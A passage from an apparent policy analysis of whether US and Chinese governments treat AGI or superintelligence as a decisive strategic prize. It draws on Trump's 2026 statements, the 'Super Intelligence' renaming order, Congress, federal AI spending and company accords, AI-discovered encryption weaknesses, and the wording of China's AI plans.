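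Trump's remarks around the slogan are a better guide than the slogan itself, and they are mostly about industry. In the CNBC interview, he went on to discuss the need to double the country's electricity supply, the chip factories going up in Arizona and the government's stake in Intel. He claimed that the United States would be "in last place" if he had not let companies build their own power plants. In a 2025 television interview, transcribed in Rev's *The Donald Trump 2025 60 Minutes Interview*, he called AI "the new internet" and "the new everything all put together". Chen (2026), in *Trump tells Nvidia's Jensen Huang that AI is 'bigger than the internet'*, reported that when Trump joined Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, on stage by phone in September 2026, he made data centres central to his economic agenda and dismissed fears about robots as a "hoax".

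Trump's largest claim, made at the UN, was that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Britain industrialised first, and for much of the nineteenth century it had the world's leading navy and conquered countries that could not match its weapons. But Germany and the United States caught up within a few generations. A prize that large might be worth fighting over, but it would not be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because Britain's lead did not last. Trump may have meant only that AI will be very big.

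Trump also used the slogan to answer people who want restrictions on AI. The day before he spoke in Ireland, Amodei had said that AI companies should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed. When a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces". *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he rejected global control of AI at the UN. Someone could use the slogan this way while expecting only a large economic gain. But Trump has repeated it to such different audiences that he probably does believe that coming second would be very bad.

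Trump's confidence is the part of his message that fits the peak hypothesis worst. He told CNBC that the United States was "substantially number one", and told the UN that it led China "by a lot". In the earlier worked example, a government facing even odds and a cost of 1 would attack only if it put the probability of being ruined by its rival's AGI above one third. A government that gives its rival less than a one-in-three chance of building AGI first can't reach that threshold, however terrible losing would be. A president who sincerely thinks his country leads by a lot might well put China's chance below one in three. But Trump takes personal credit for the lead, which gives him a strong reason to exaggerate it in public, and his private estimate of it could be lower.

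Trump continued the theme in November in a live Fox News interview from Shenzhen, during what the interviewer called a "high-stakes trip" (Roll Call, *Jacqui Heinrich and Laura Ingraham of Fox News Interview Donald Trump*, 2026). The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) release promoted the interview as a message of "American resurgence" and listed super intelligence, Iran and "the path ahead" among its subjects.

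On 4 December Trump told reporters that the microchip was the most powerful weapon in the world and that whoever won the race for super intelligence would win. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti carried the remark in translation in *Трамп назвал микрочип самым мощным оружием в мире* (2026). Trump was defending Huang when he made the remark, which is on its face his most military about AI. Life.ru's *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем* (2026) explains that Huang had just answered questions in the Senate about whether advanced chips had reached China despite export controls. Trump credited Huang with the American lead. According to Vesti's *Трамп назвал самое мощное оружие современности* (2026), he contrasted chips with machine guns, and he had often said before that nobody can develop the newest weapons without chips. On that reading, the chip is a weapon because modern weapons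 need it, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.

Trump never said in these remarks when AGI or superintelligence would arrive, and he never suggested using force to stop China from building it. The remarks are evidence for a loose version of the second belief and, if anything, against the third.

### The order renaming AI

American statements have been harder to interpret since 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, except where a statute requires the old one.

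*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition of superintelligence, which refers to the existing legal definition of AI rather than creating a new category of technology. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of goals that people have set. This includes spam filters and the software that suggests films on a streaming service. The official meaning of "superintelligence" is therefore very different from the usual one.

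Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). That could change, because he also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Trump objected to the old name because, he told the UN, "artificial" made the technology seem fake. He had made the same complaint in July 2025, when he launched the Action Plan and said that AI was not artificial but "genius". In the order, he argued that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined the term "artificial intelligence", and that they amplify human ingenuity. This claim about capability is reasonable, but it is much weaker than saying that machines have surpassed human minds or soon will.

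In his UN speech, Trump first gave the slogan in its old form, about whoever wins AI, and then corrected himself, saying "now I say, whoever wins SI". Innocent has him going on to say "whoever wins Superintelligence wins", with the technical term as one word. Stan gives it as two words and warns that outlets' versions of the speech differ. The two spellings sound the same, but the one-word version looks like a statement about superintelligence in the technical sense.

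The White House made a similar change on its website. When it published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order, the site's menu listed "Lead the World in AI" among the president's top priorities. By the time of the Shenzhen interview, the entry read "Lead the World in SI" but still linked to the same page.

Other agencies have been less thorough in adopting the new name. Giella found that the State Department calls Pax Silica its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their descriptions. In October, *Trump launching 'Super Intelligence Force' to ensure American dominance* (Sorace, 2026) reported on another initiative with the new name. Under the order's definition, that headline refers to AI in general, so it is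 not the striking evidence for the peak hypothesis that it would have been a year earlier.

The date of a statement is therefore a rough guide to its meaning. American officials who talked about superintelligence before September 2026 probably meant it in the usual sense. After that, "super intelligence" or "SI" in executive branch usage means AI unless the context shows otherwise, so using the term is not evidence that the speaker believes in superintelligence. The order may also hide such a belief, because officials who want to discuss superintelligence now have no separate word for it.

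RIA Novosti translated Trump's December remark with the Russian word for superintelligence, and its editors added a note explaining that this is what the American authorities call AI. A Chinese official who read a translation without such a note could easily think Trump was announcing a race for superintelligence that he intends to win.

Trump occasionally plays on the older meaning. "Sometimes it might be too super", he said on 4 December, joking about the name, and added that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". He may also have been a little concerned.

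### Congress

Members of Congress disagree about whether advanced AI is a prize. AsiaOne reported that in September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, who is close to Trump, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge to China "would be a national security threat". That is a much weaker claim than saying China would dominate permanently, and governments describe many things as national security threats, including imported steel. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, wanted action to slow AI development. Neither gave concrete steps.

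The Senate's most careful treatment of AGI is a 2024 roadmap by a bipartisan group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. They asked Senate committees to better define AGI, estimate its likelihood and assess the size of its risks. The senators took the possibility of AGI seriously, but they were still seeking a definition and had not decided that it was near or would be decisive.

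Some legislators have since concluded that AGI is mainly a hazard. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control and use as a weapon by foreign adversaries. Hawley is also one of the Senate's harshest critics of China, so a legislator can worry about both China and losing control of AI.

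Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further a year later with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. In December, Giella reports, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and an "exploding and dangerous technology", and again urged a ban. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors are two of the more left-wing members of Congress, so it is poor evidence of what the government as a whole believes.

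Still, the sponsors appear to believe more firmly than Trump does that superintelligence is near, since few people would spend political effort on banning something they thought was decades away. They disagree with him about whether building it first would bring an advantage. If nobody can control a superintelligence, whoever builds it first gains no advantage, and the United States has no reason to race.

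A government that thought a Chinese superintelligence would escape and kill everyone would have at least as strong a motive to attack as one that feared Chinese domination, so this view doesn't necessarily make war less likely. But it would make the commitment problem easier to solve, because a country that expects to die along with everyone else has its own reason to keep a promise not to build superintelligence, while one that expects to gain dominance will be tempted to break it. This would work only if China's leaders saw the same danger, and an American statute cannot bind Chinese companies.

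Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has kept the distinction that Trump's order blurred. Giella quotes his prediction that from 2027 Congress will use "SI" only for frontier models that are close to, or have reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". If he is right, "SI" will mean all AI in White House documents but superintelligence, or something close to it, in congressional ones.

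## How the United States funds and controls advanced AI

Trump can say that whoever wins AI wins without committing to anything, so his government's budgets and rules are better evidence of what it believes. A government convinced that AGI would be decisive would probably want to own it. It might fund a state programme, take control of the leading laboratories, classify their research and guard their models against foreign spies. The United States did all of this, in some form, for the atomic bomb.

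### The money

The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion through 1945. In its most expensive year it took roughly 0.4% of national output, about the same share as the Apollo programme at its peak. That share of today's American economy would be more than $120 billion a year.

Private companies already spend several times that. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft told investors to expect about $650 billion of combined capital spending that year. Most of it is for data centres, though some pays for warehouses and foreign sites. The total is around 2% of American output, five times the share spent on the Manhattan Project.

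Federal spending is far smaller, and most of it has little to do with AGI. Agencies spent roughly $3 billion a year on AI research in the mid-2020s, including university grants and medical work. The Pentagon asked for another $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, mainly drones and other unmanned vehicles. Even if all of this counted as AGI spending, it would come to about an eighth of a Manhattan Project, and very little of it pays for training frontier models.

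These figures could leave out a secret programme. But one on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost more than the combined 2026 budget request of all the American intelligence agencies, which was about $115 billion. A much smaller secret project is possible, though it would have to compete for chips with some of the world's richest companies.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump created the Genesis Mission through an order that called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project (White House, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). Members of his administration also compared its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, as McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics.

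The comparison to the Manhattan Project greatly overstates the mission's scale. The order contains no budget, and its main steps depend on funding from Congress. Congress set aside $150 million for scientific AI models in July 2025, and that December the Energy Department announced a little over $320 million for the mission. The December amount is less than 0.3% of the cost of a modern Manhattan Project.

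Genesis is a platform for doing science with AI. It combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, which researchers will use to train models for particular fields. AI agents will then propose hypotheses and test them, in some cases by running robotic laboratories. Trump gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the platform, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to show it working on one of them.

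The order does not mention AGI. The Department of Energy's (2025) stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That would be an enormous achievement, but a gradual one, and other countries could copy many of the resulting discoveries.

Genesis is somewhat relevant to the dominance doctrine, in which AI takes over research and a small lead compounds. The order promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development", and its list of fields includes semiconductors. But the doctrine is about AI that improves AI, and most of the fields on the list are other sciences. The government is also leaving private companies to develop the best models. E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the many companies that signed memorandums to support the mission.

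### What the Pentagon buys

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies were to develop prototypes that adapt their AI to military work, including agents that carry out tasks in several steps. Even the combined maximum of $800 million would cover only a small part of the cost of building AGI, though it is a reasonable price for trying out software from four suppliers.

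The small sums are stronger evidence that the government is not rushing to build AGI than the choice of four rival suppliers is. A government that wanted AGI as fast as possible might also back several teams, as the Manhattan Project pursued several ways of enriching uranium at once, but it would give each team far more money.

Congress has dealt with AGI mainly by asking the Pentagon to study it. The defence authorisation act for 2026 created a steering committee, led by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to forecast where advanced AI is going, examine what rivals are doing and plan how the armed forces should adopt and oversee the technology. Congress asked for a report by the end of January 2027. That schedule is slow for anyone who expects AGI in 2027, but the committee's creation shows that some legislators thought AGI plausible enough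 to need a plan.

In the previous year's act, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This provision concerns accidents and loss of control rather than who builds AGI first.

### Compulsion and cooperation

The government has sometimes used, or threatened to use, compulsory powers over AI companies. In a 2023 executive order, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make developers report their largest training runs, their safety tests and how they protected their models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

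Hegseth threatened to use the same law much more forcefully in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth warned that he might compel the company to cooperate or label it a risk to the military supply chain, which would discourage defence contractors from using its products. Amodei said the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential and the other that it was a danger.

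When Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth applied the label. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California suspended the measures in March.

This is the closest Washington has publicly come to commandeering a leading laboratory, and it fits the second belief badly. The dispute was about the terms on which soldiers could use an existing product. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic is roughly what a government would do if it thought frontier AI was indispensable. But he then chose the punishment that pushed one of the country's best AI developers away from the military and threatened its business. Someone who believed that whichever company reached AGI first would decide the balance of power would be unlikely to do that, unless he was confident that the other American companies would get there just as soon.

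Trump then turned to voluntary cooperation. On 21 May he called off signing an order on advanced AI, saying he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Fortune (2026) also reported that he feared dulling America's edge. He signed a revised order on 2 June, which cut the government's early access to new models from the 90 days in earlier drafts to 30 (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

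The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the job of identifying "covered frontier models" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The director decides using classified tests of how well models can attack and defend computers. Developers can then choose to let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump specified that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing.

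The tests measure hacking skill, so a model far from AGI could qualify. A month's head start with the best hacking tools would be useful to an agency that also spies on foreign governments. But the order allows for limits on how the government uses the models, and the agencies' main task under it is to fix weaknesses in American systems. Separately, GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes agreements under which a centre in the Commerce Department tests Google, Microsoft and xAI models before release.

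### The September accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page document morally binding, but it creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026). The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes the accord as voluntary. That day the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

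*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By the end of that month, each should have an internal team to monitor safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. They have no deadline for finishing the audits.

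The task force that arranged these dates seems more military. The administration calls it the Super Intelligence Force, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His role suggests that the White House sees advanced AI as a security problem. But the task force chose to start mostly with what AI might do to Americans. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it commissioned a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The task force has 120 days to work out what the government should do.

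Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor and keeps control of its research. A government trying to capture a decisive prize would want to know how far each laboratory has progressed and have the power to direct its work, so the accord makes more sense as an attempt to prevent accidents without slowing anyone down.

### Secrecy and model weights

A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. If AGI were decisive and the United States built it first, a spy who stole the weights could erase its lead. Guarding them would therefore be among the most urgent tasks for a government that held the second belief.

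RAND researchers concluded in a 2024 study of model security that companies would need help from the national security community to withstand the most capable state attackers. Washington has taken some steps in that direction. In the act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI it buys, and one aim of Trump's June order is to protect American intellectual property from foreign theft. None of the accord's December or January commitments specifically concerns foreign spies.

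The administration also encourages American companies to publish the weights of some models because it wants the world to build on American models. Anyone, including the Chinese army, can then use them. The administration did not ask companies to publish their most powerful models. Still, this policy differs considerably from practice in the early 1940s, when physicists stopped publishing work on nuclear fission because they feared helping Germany.

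### The December code-breaking discoveries

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government a secret of obvious value to spies, that some of the encryption used on the internet is weaker than experts had thought. Researchers at the two companies had discovered this independently while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so affected systems have to change their method of encryption.

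Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they promptly told the American government about their findings and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The government got early warning and a say over publication without owning the laboratories, and neither company cited a law requiring any of this.

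The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. In June, Trump had given agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own transitions in the first half of 2027. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

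The United States had also told Britain about the discovery through classified channels. On 3 December, the technology chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that it was new and valid. When asked who had made it and why the details were secret, he said those were questions "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

A government that wanted to use the weaknesses mainly as a weapon had a strong reason to keep them secret. Britain concealed for decades that it had read German messages in the Second World War, and if it had warned its own banks about the flaws in Germany's cipher machines, Germany would have changed the machines. The December warning gave Chinese officials the same notice as American ones to replace their encryption. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA described the problem as one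 of defence and partnership with industry, and saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

But the NSA can defend American networks and still attack foreign ones. Spies record encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. In a warning reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA accuses adversaries of doing this, and it presumably does the same. Because new encryption protects only new messages, the agency could help everyone switch and still read years of old Chinese traffic, if the weaknesses affect the methods China used.

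The affected encryption methods might include elliptic curves, which China's national standard for public-key encryption uses. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, which received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography needed replacing. But he did not confirm that elliptic curves were affected, and NSA officials named no broken algorithm.

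The secrecy also hides how long the agencies knew. The companies found the weaknesses "in recent months", so the NSA could have used them before warning anyone. The NSA has kept this kind of secret before. In the 1970s, IBM designed an American encryption standard to resist an attack that academics had not yet discovered, and kept the attack secret at the NSA's request until others found it around 1990.

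The best guess is that officials saw the weaknesses more as a danger to the United States than as an opportunity. American companies and agencies depend heavily on the same cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". If officials had expected no one else to learn of the weaknesses for many years, they could have replaced American encryption more quietly. Their hurry suggests that they expected others to make the same discoveries. That expectation fits poorly with a belief that AI will give one country a lasting lead.

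Chinese officials may have seen the warning differently. They now know that American AI has found real weaknesses in encryption and that the American government knows what they are, but they don't know which Chinese messages the American government can read. A cautious Chinese planner would have to consider that these might include some military communications.

### Leaving the prize to companies

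A government can believe that AGI is decisive and still leave companies to build it. In 1942 no company was building an atomic bomb, so the army had to organise the work. Today several American companies are racing to build AGI with far more money than the government would probably provide. Taking them over could slow the work by driving away researchers and investors. On this view, Trump's reluctance to "get in the way" is what you would expect from a president who believes AGI is decisive and thinks the United States is winning.

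The government could also let companies develop advanced AI and then buy what it needs. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that it might buy "highly strategic capabilities" from companies that remain independent, and they cite the 2025 defence contracts as a sign of its interest. The United States already buys most of its weapons from private contractors.

This argument is good, and it greatly weakens the evidence from spending. Suppose that 70% of governments in America's position would leave the work to companies if they believed AGI was a decisive prize, and that nearly all would if they didn't. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that Washington believed this should then lower it only to about 41% on learning that it had no state programme.

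The weak rules on security and secrecy are harder to explain this way. A company racing its competitors will tend to spend too little on stopping spies, because vetting staff and isolating computers slow its researchers down, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on the rest of the country. A government that believed in the prize would have good reason to insist on strict protection even if it left everything else to the market, because it could take over a laboratory later but could not get stolen weights back. Suppose two in ten governments that believed in the prize would leave security mostly to the companies, and nearly all governments that did not believe in it would do so. Starting from the same even odds, the probability that the United States believes in the prize would then fall to about 17%.

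Those numbers are guesses, and governments often neglect dangers they believe are real. The US government may also have secret security arrangements with the laboratories. But a public record of modest contracts, voluntary audits and encouragement to publish model weights is much more likely if most officials see AI as an important industry with military uses than if they see it as a decisive strategic prize.

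China's leaders may not distinguish as sharply between American companies and the American state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Hundreds of billions of dollars in private data centres, with the NSA testing the models and the director of national intelligence leading the task force, could look very much like a Manhattan Project to someone who thinks that way.

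## What China's national plans say about AGI

The Chinese government publishes multi-year AI plans that officials have to organise their work around, so the plans are a good place to look for the four beliefs. However, specialists disagree about whether *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), the term the plans use, means AGI.

### The translation dispute

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the Chinese term that literally translates as "general artificial intelligence" plainly means AGI. They told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that Pei Wang proposed it for the same concept that his colleague, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, popularised as "AGI" in the early 2000s. They also said their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

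The case for translating the Chinese term as "general-purpose AI" rests on how officials use it. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's latest five-year plan, Johanna Costigan argues that the word for "general" describes a tool's range of uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually compare the machine with a human mind. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, cites a 2023 article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that explained the term by contrasting general AI with "specialised" AI, which can only do particular tasks. By that standard, a chatbot that can write a poem and correct a spreadsheet is already fairly general.

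But the passage Chan translates also calls general AI "strong AI", and describes a system that draws inferences as people do and solves unfamiliar problems creatively. Heide reports in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the state-run *Economic Daily* defined general AI as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Both definitions require more than versatility, but less than the usual definition of AGI does.

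Chinese state media have not settled on an English translation of the Chinese term for AGI. When the Politburo, the Party's top 24 or so officials, used the term in April 2023, Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023) translated it as "artificial general intelligence", while Global Times (2023) used "universal artificial intelligence". CSET translated the title of an essay by the AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu as *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, and added a note that the term can also be translated as "artificial general intelligence".

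A clause in China's current five-year plan can be translated as either "explore development paths for artificial general intelligence" or "explore development paths for general-purpose AI". The first translation suggests that planners are pursuing a research goal nobody has clearly reached, while the second suggests they may only be looking for better ways to build the kind of models they already have.

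Wang coined the Chinese term for AGI, and Hannas and Chang are probably right that "AGI" is a fair translation of it. But officials have extended the term to large language models, as some English speakers have done with "AGI", so its use alone is weak evidence of what officials expect. The measures each plan sets out for general AI are more useful evidence.

### The 2017 plan

The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* is the document people most often cite as proof that China wants to win in AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in July 2017, the year after AlphaGo's victory at Go, and set goals for three dates.

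| Year | Position China should reach | Core AI industry | Including related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the "primary AI innovation center" | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

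These goals are about AI as a whole. A country could meet all of them with excellent speech recognition, factory robots and self-driving cars.

General AI appears in a box of research topics, at the end of the first of eight entries on basic theory. That entry covers learning from large amounts of data. Chan translates the phrase as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories". The plan's English translators wrote "common AI data models and theories", so a search of their version for "AGI" or "general" would miss it. Under either translation, the State Council was asking researchers to work on mathematics. It didn't set a date for building general AI or assign anyone to build it.

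The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* treats this phrase as evidence that the Party's idea of frontier AI has always included AGI. That is a lot to infer from one item in a long list. The same plan has a bolder passage about "blended" intelligence, in which people and machines think together and the result should "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". So its drafters were willing to include ambitious research, but they didn't make general AI the purpose of the plan.

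The language most relevant to the second belief is in the opening lines, where the State Council called on China to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI, seize the "strategic initiative" and occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology. The State Council clearly thought that leading was valuable for China's economy and security, and that developed countries were trying to lead too. But a first-mover advantage can be an ordinary head start, like a phone company's in a new market, and the State Council never wrote that the leader would be impossible to catch. It could hardly have believed this about AI in general, because it admitted that China was behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and planned to overtake them within 13 years.

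### One sentence from the Politburo

On 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo met to discuss the economy. Xinhua's English summary included the sentence "Importance must be attached to the development of artificial general intelligence", followed by calls for an environment that favours innovation and for high alert against risks. Jiang and Feng of the *South China Morning Post* reported that this was the first Politburo statement to mention AGI. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* noted that it seemed to be the first use of the term in a statement attributed to Xi.

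Lower-ranking officials had used the term "AGI" before. In 2019 the newspaper of China's top prosecutors published an opinion piece on who would be criminally liable for the acts of "AGI robots". In 2021 the Beijing city government began funding an "AGI Innovation Park", but neither the article nor the park caused much alarm abroad.

The Politburo's support mattered more, but its sentence on AGI was part of a summary that also covered unpaid bills, housing, grain and the summer electricity supply. The sentence came between a call for more electric car charging points and a better power grid, and a passage on consumer demand. China's leaders seem to have noticed ChatGPT and decided that the country needed a strong industry of its own in this kind of AI. The placement suggests that they did not think they were discussing the future balance of world power.

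The sentence still had quick effects. Within weeks, according to Heide, the Beijing city government published measures to promote general AI and a partnership plan for the industry. The city is home to many of China's leading AI companies and institutes, so its policies matter more than most cities'.

Beijing's officials focused on what developers of large language models were short of. They described the need for computing power as "urgent", and planned to pool and subsidise capacity from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre. If that was not enough, they would look for more in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. They set up a data partnership with nine initial members to supply better training material. They also wanted research on reasoning, autonomous agents, and alternatives to the dominant route to general AI.

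The safety measures would require a security assessment for models able to influence public opinion on a large scale, a typical concern of Chinese regulators. The officials also wanted more work on "intent alignment" (getting a model to do what people actually want), a central problem for American companies trying to build AGI.

Heide sees the measures as a clear shift towards the approach of companies like OpenAI and DeepMind. Chan finds them hardly different from ordinary AI policy, because they offer the usual support for computing, data and applications and don't describe a radical change in society. These readings are compatible, because Beijing's officials were paying for the kind of research that American companies hoped would lead to AGI, but there is little sign that they shared the companies' expectations for it.

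### The "AI Plus" plan

The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025), usually called the "AI Plus" plan, calls for using AI in six areas: science, industry, consumption, people's welfare, government and international cooperation. It asks for better crop breeding, AI tutors, health assistants, help with elderly care, and smarter bidding for public contracts. The plan has little to do with inventing new kinds of AI and never mentions general AI.

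The State Council's targets are for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035. The State Council didn't explain what the percentages measure, which makes them hard to check. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German research institute MERICS, Arcesati calls the percentage targets aspirational and reports the view that they signal to Party officials and companies where to put their efforts.

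These dates fit badly with the belief that AGI is near. A government that expected AGI by 2030 would probably not plan for a gradual rise in the use of smart devices and a new economy in 2035. It would at least be likely to say more about jobs. The State Council did promise to use AI to assess employment risks and to steer innovation towards areas that create many jobs, but these measures prepare for a difficult transition rather than for the end of most office work.

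The plan also contains measures that a state racing for AGI might want. The State Council called for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters, more efficient ways of training models, and "multi-path technology exploration", which means supporting several approaches to AI at once. Jamestown argues from this kind of evidence that Beijing is combining diffusion and AGI in one state-directed project rather than choosing between them. That is plausible as far as research goes, but better models would also help the tutors and health assistants, so these measures don't show which aim is driving the other.

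The State Council strongly promotes open-source AI and has encouraged universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. It has also described AI as an "international public good", a phrase that commits China to nothing and is partly aimed at developing countries whose support it wants. Rewarding people for publishing their work is more substantial and, like Washington's encouragement of open weights, fits poorly with a belief that AGI is a decisive prize.

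### General AI in the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, covers all Chinese policy to 2030, from railways to pensions. It is the first five-year plan written since ChatGPT was released. Martin Chorzempa, writing for DigiChina, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan.

EUCLERA's full translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, mentions general AI in one clause, in chapter 12, which covers the supply of computing power, algorithms and data. The planners want to encourage innovation in agents, robots, groups of cooperating machines and AI that handles several kinds of media, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese sentence, quoted in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively". It is also vaguer than the English, because 探索通用人工智能发展路径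 could mean exploring routes that lead to general AI or exploring ways to develop general AI further. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) kept some of this vagueness with "development paths of artificial general intelligence".

The next sentence clarifies the term "general AI" a little. In it, the planners ask for "general-purpose large language models" to develop alongside models for particular industries. They evidently think China already has general-purpose models. Listing "general AI" separately as something to explore would be odd if it meant the same thing, so they probably meant something closer to AGI.

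Costigan says this clause is as close as the plan gets to mentioning AGI. Another candidate is a task in a box on frontier science to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a stronger verb than "explore", but the task comes under brain research, at the end of an entry about recording neural activity and treating brain diseases. The box's entry on AI contains nothing similar. It covers chips, software, new model designs, data security, and research on how models reach their decisions.

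Elsewhere, the planners use stronger language for goals they consider urgent. They call for "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in computer chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Neither AI nor general AI is on this list. The planners use milder language for other goals, such as to "explore" giving schoolchildren spring and autumn holidays, in EUCLERA's translation.

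The urgency about chips is consistent with a race for AGI, because a government in that race would need advanced chips more than almost anything else. But China also needs chips for cars, phones and missiles, and the United States has been restricting its access to them since 2022. The rest of the list suggests the planners were worried about everything they might be unable to buy from abroad.

China's planners may understand what AI researchers mean by AGI but doubt that it will arrive by 2030. One writer in the online discussion instead took a single half-sentence about "the most important invention in the history of mankind" as a sign that the planners don't understand the term.

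### What a clause is worth

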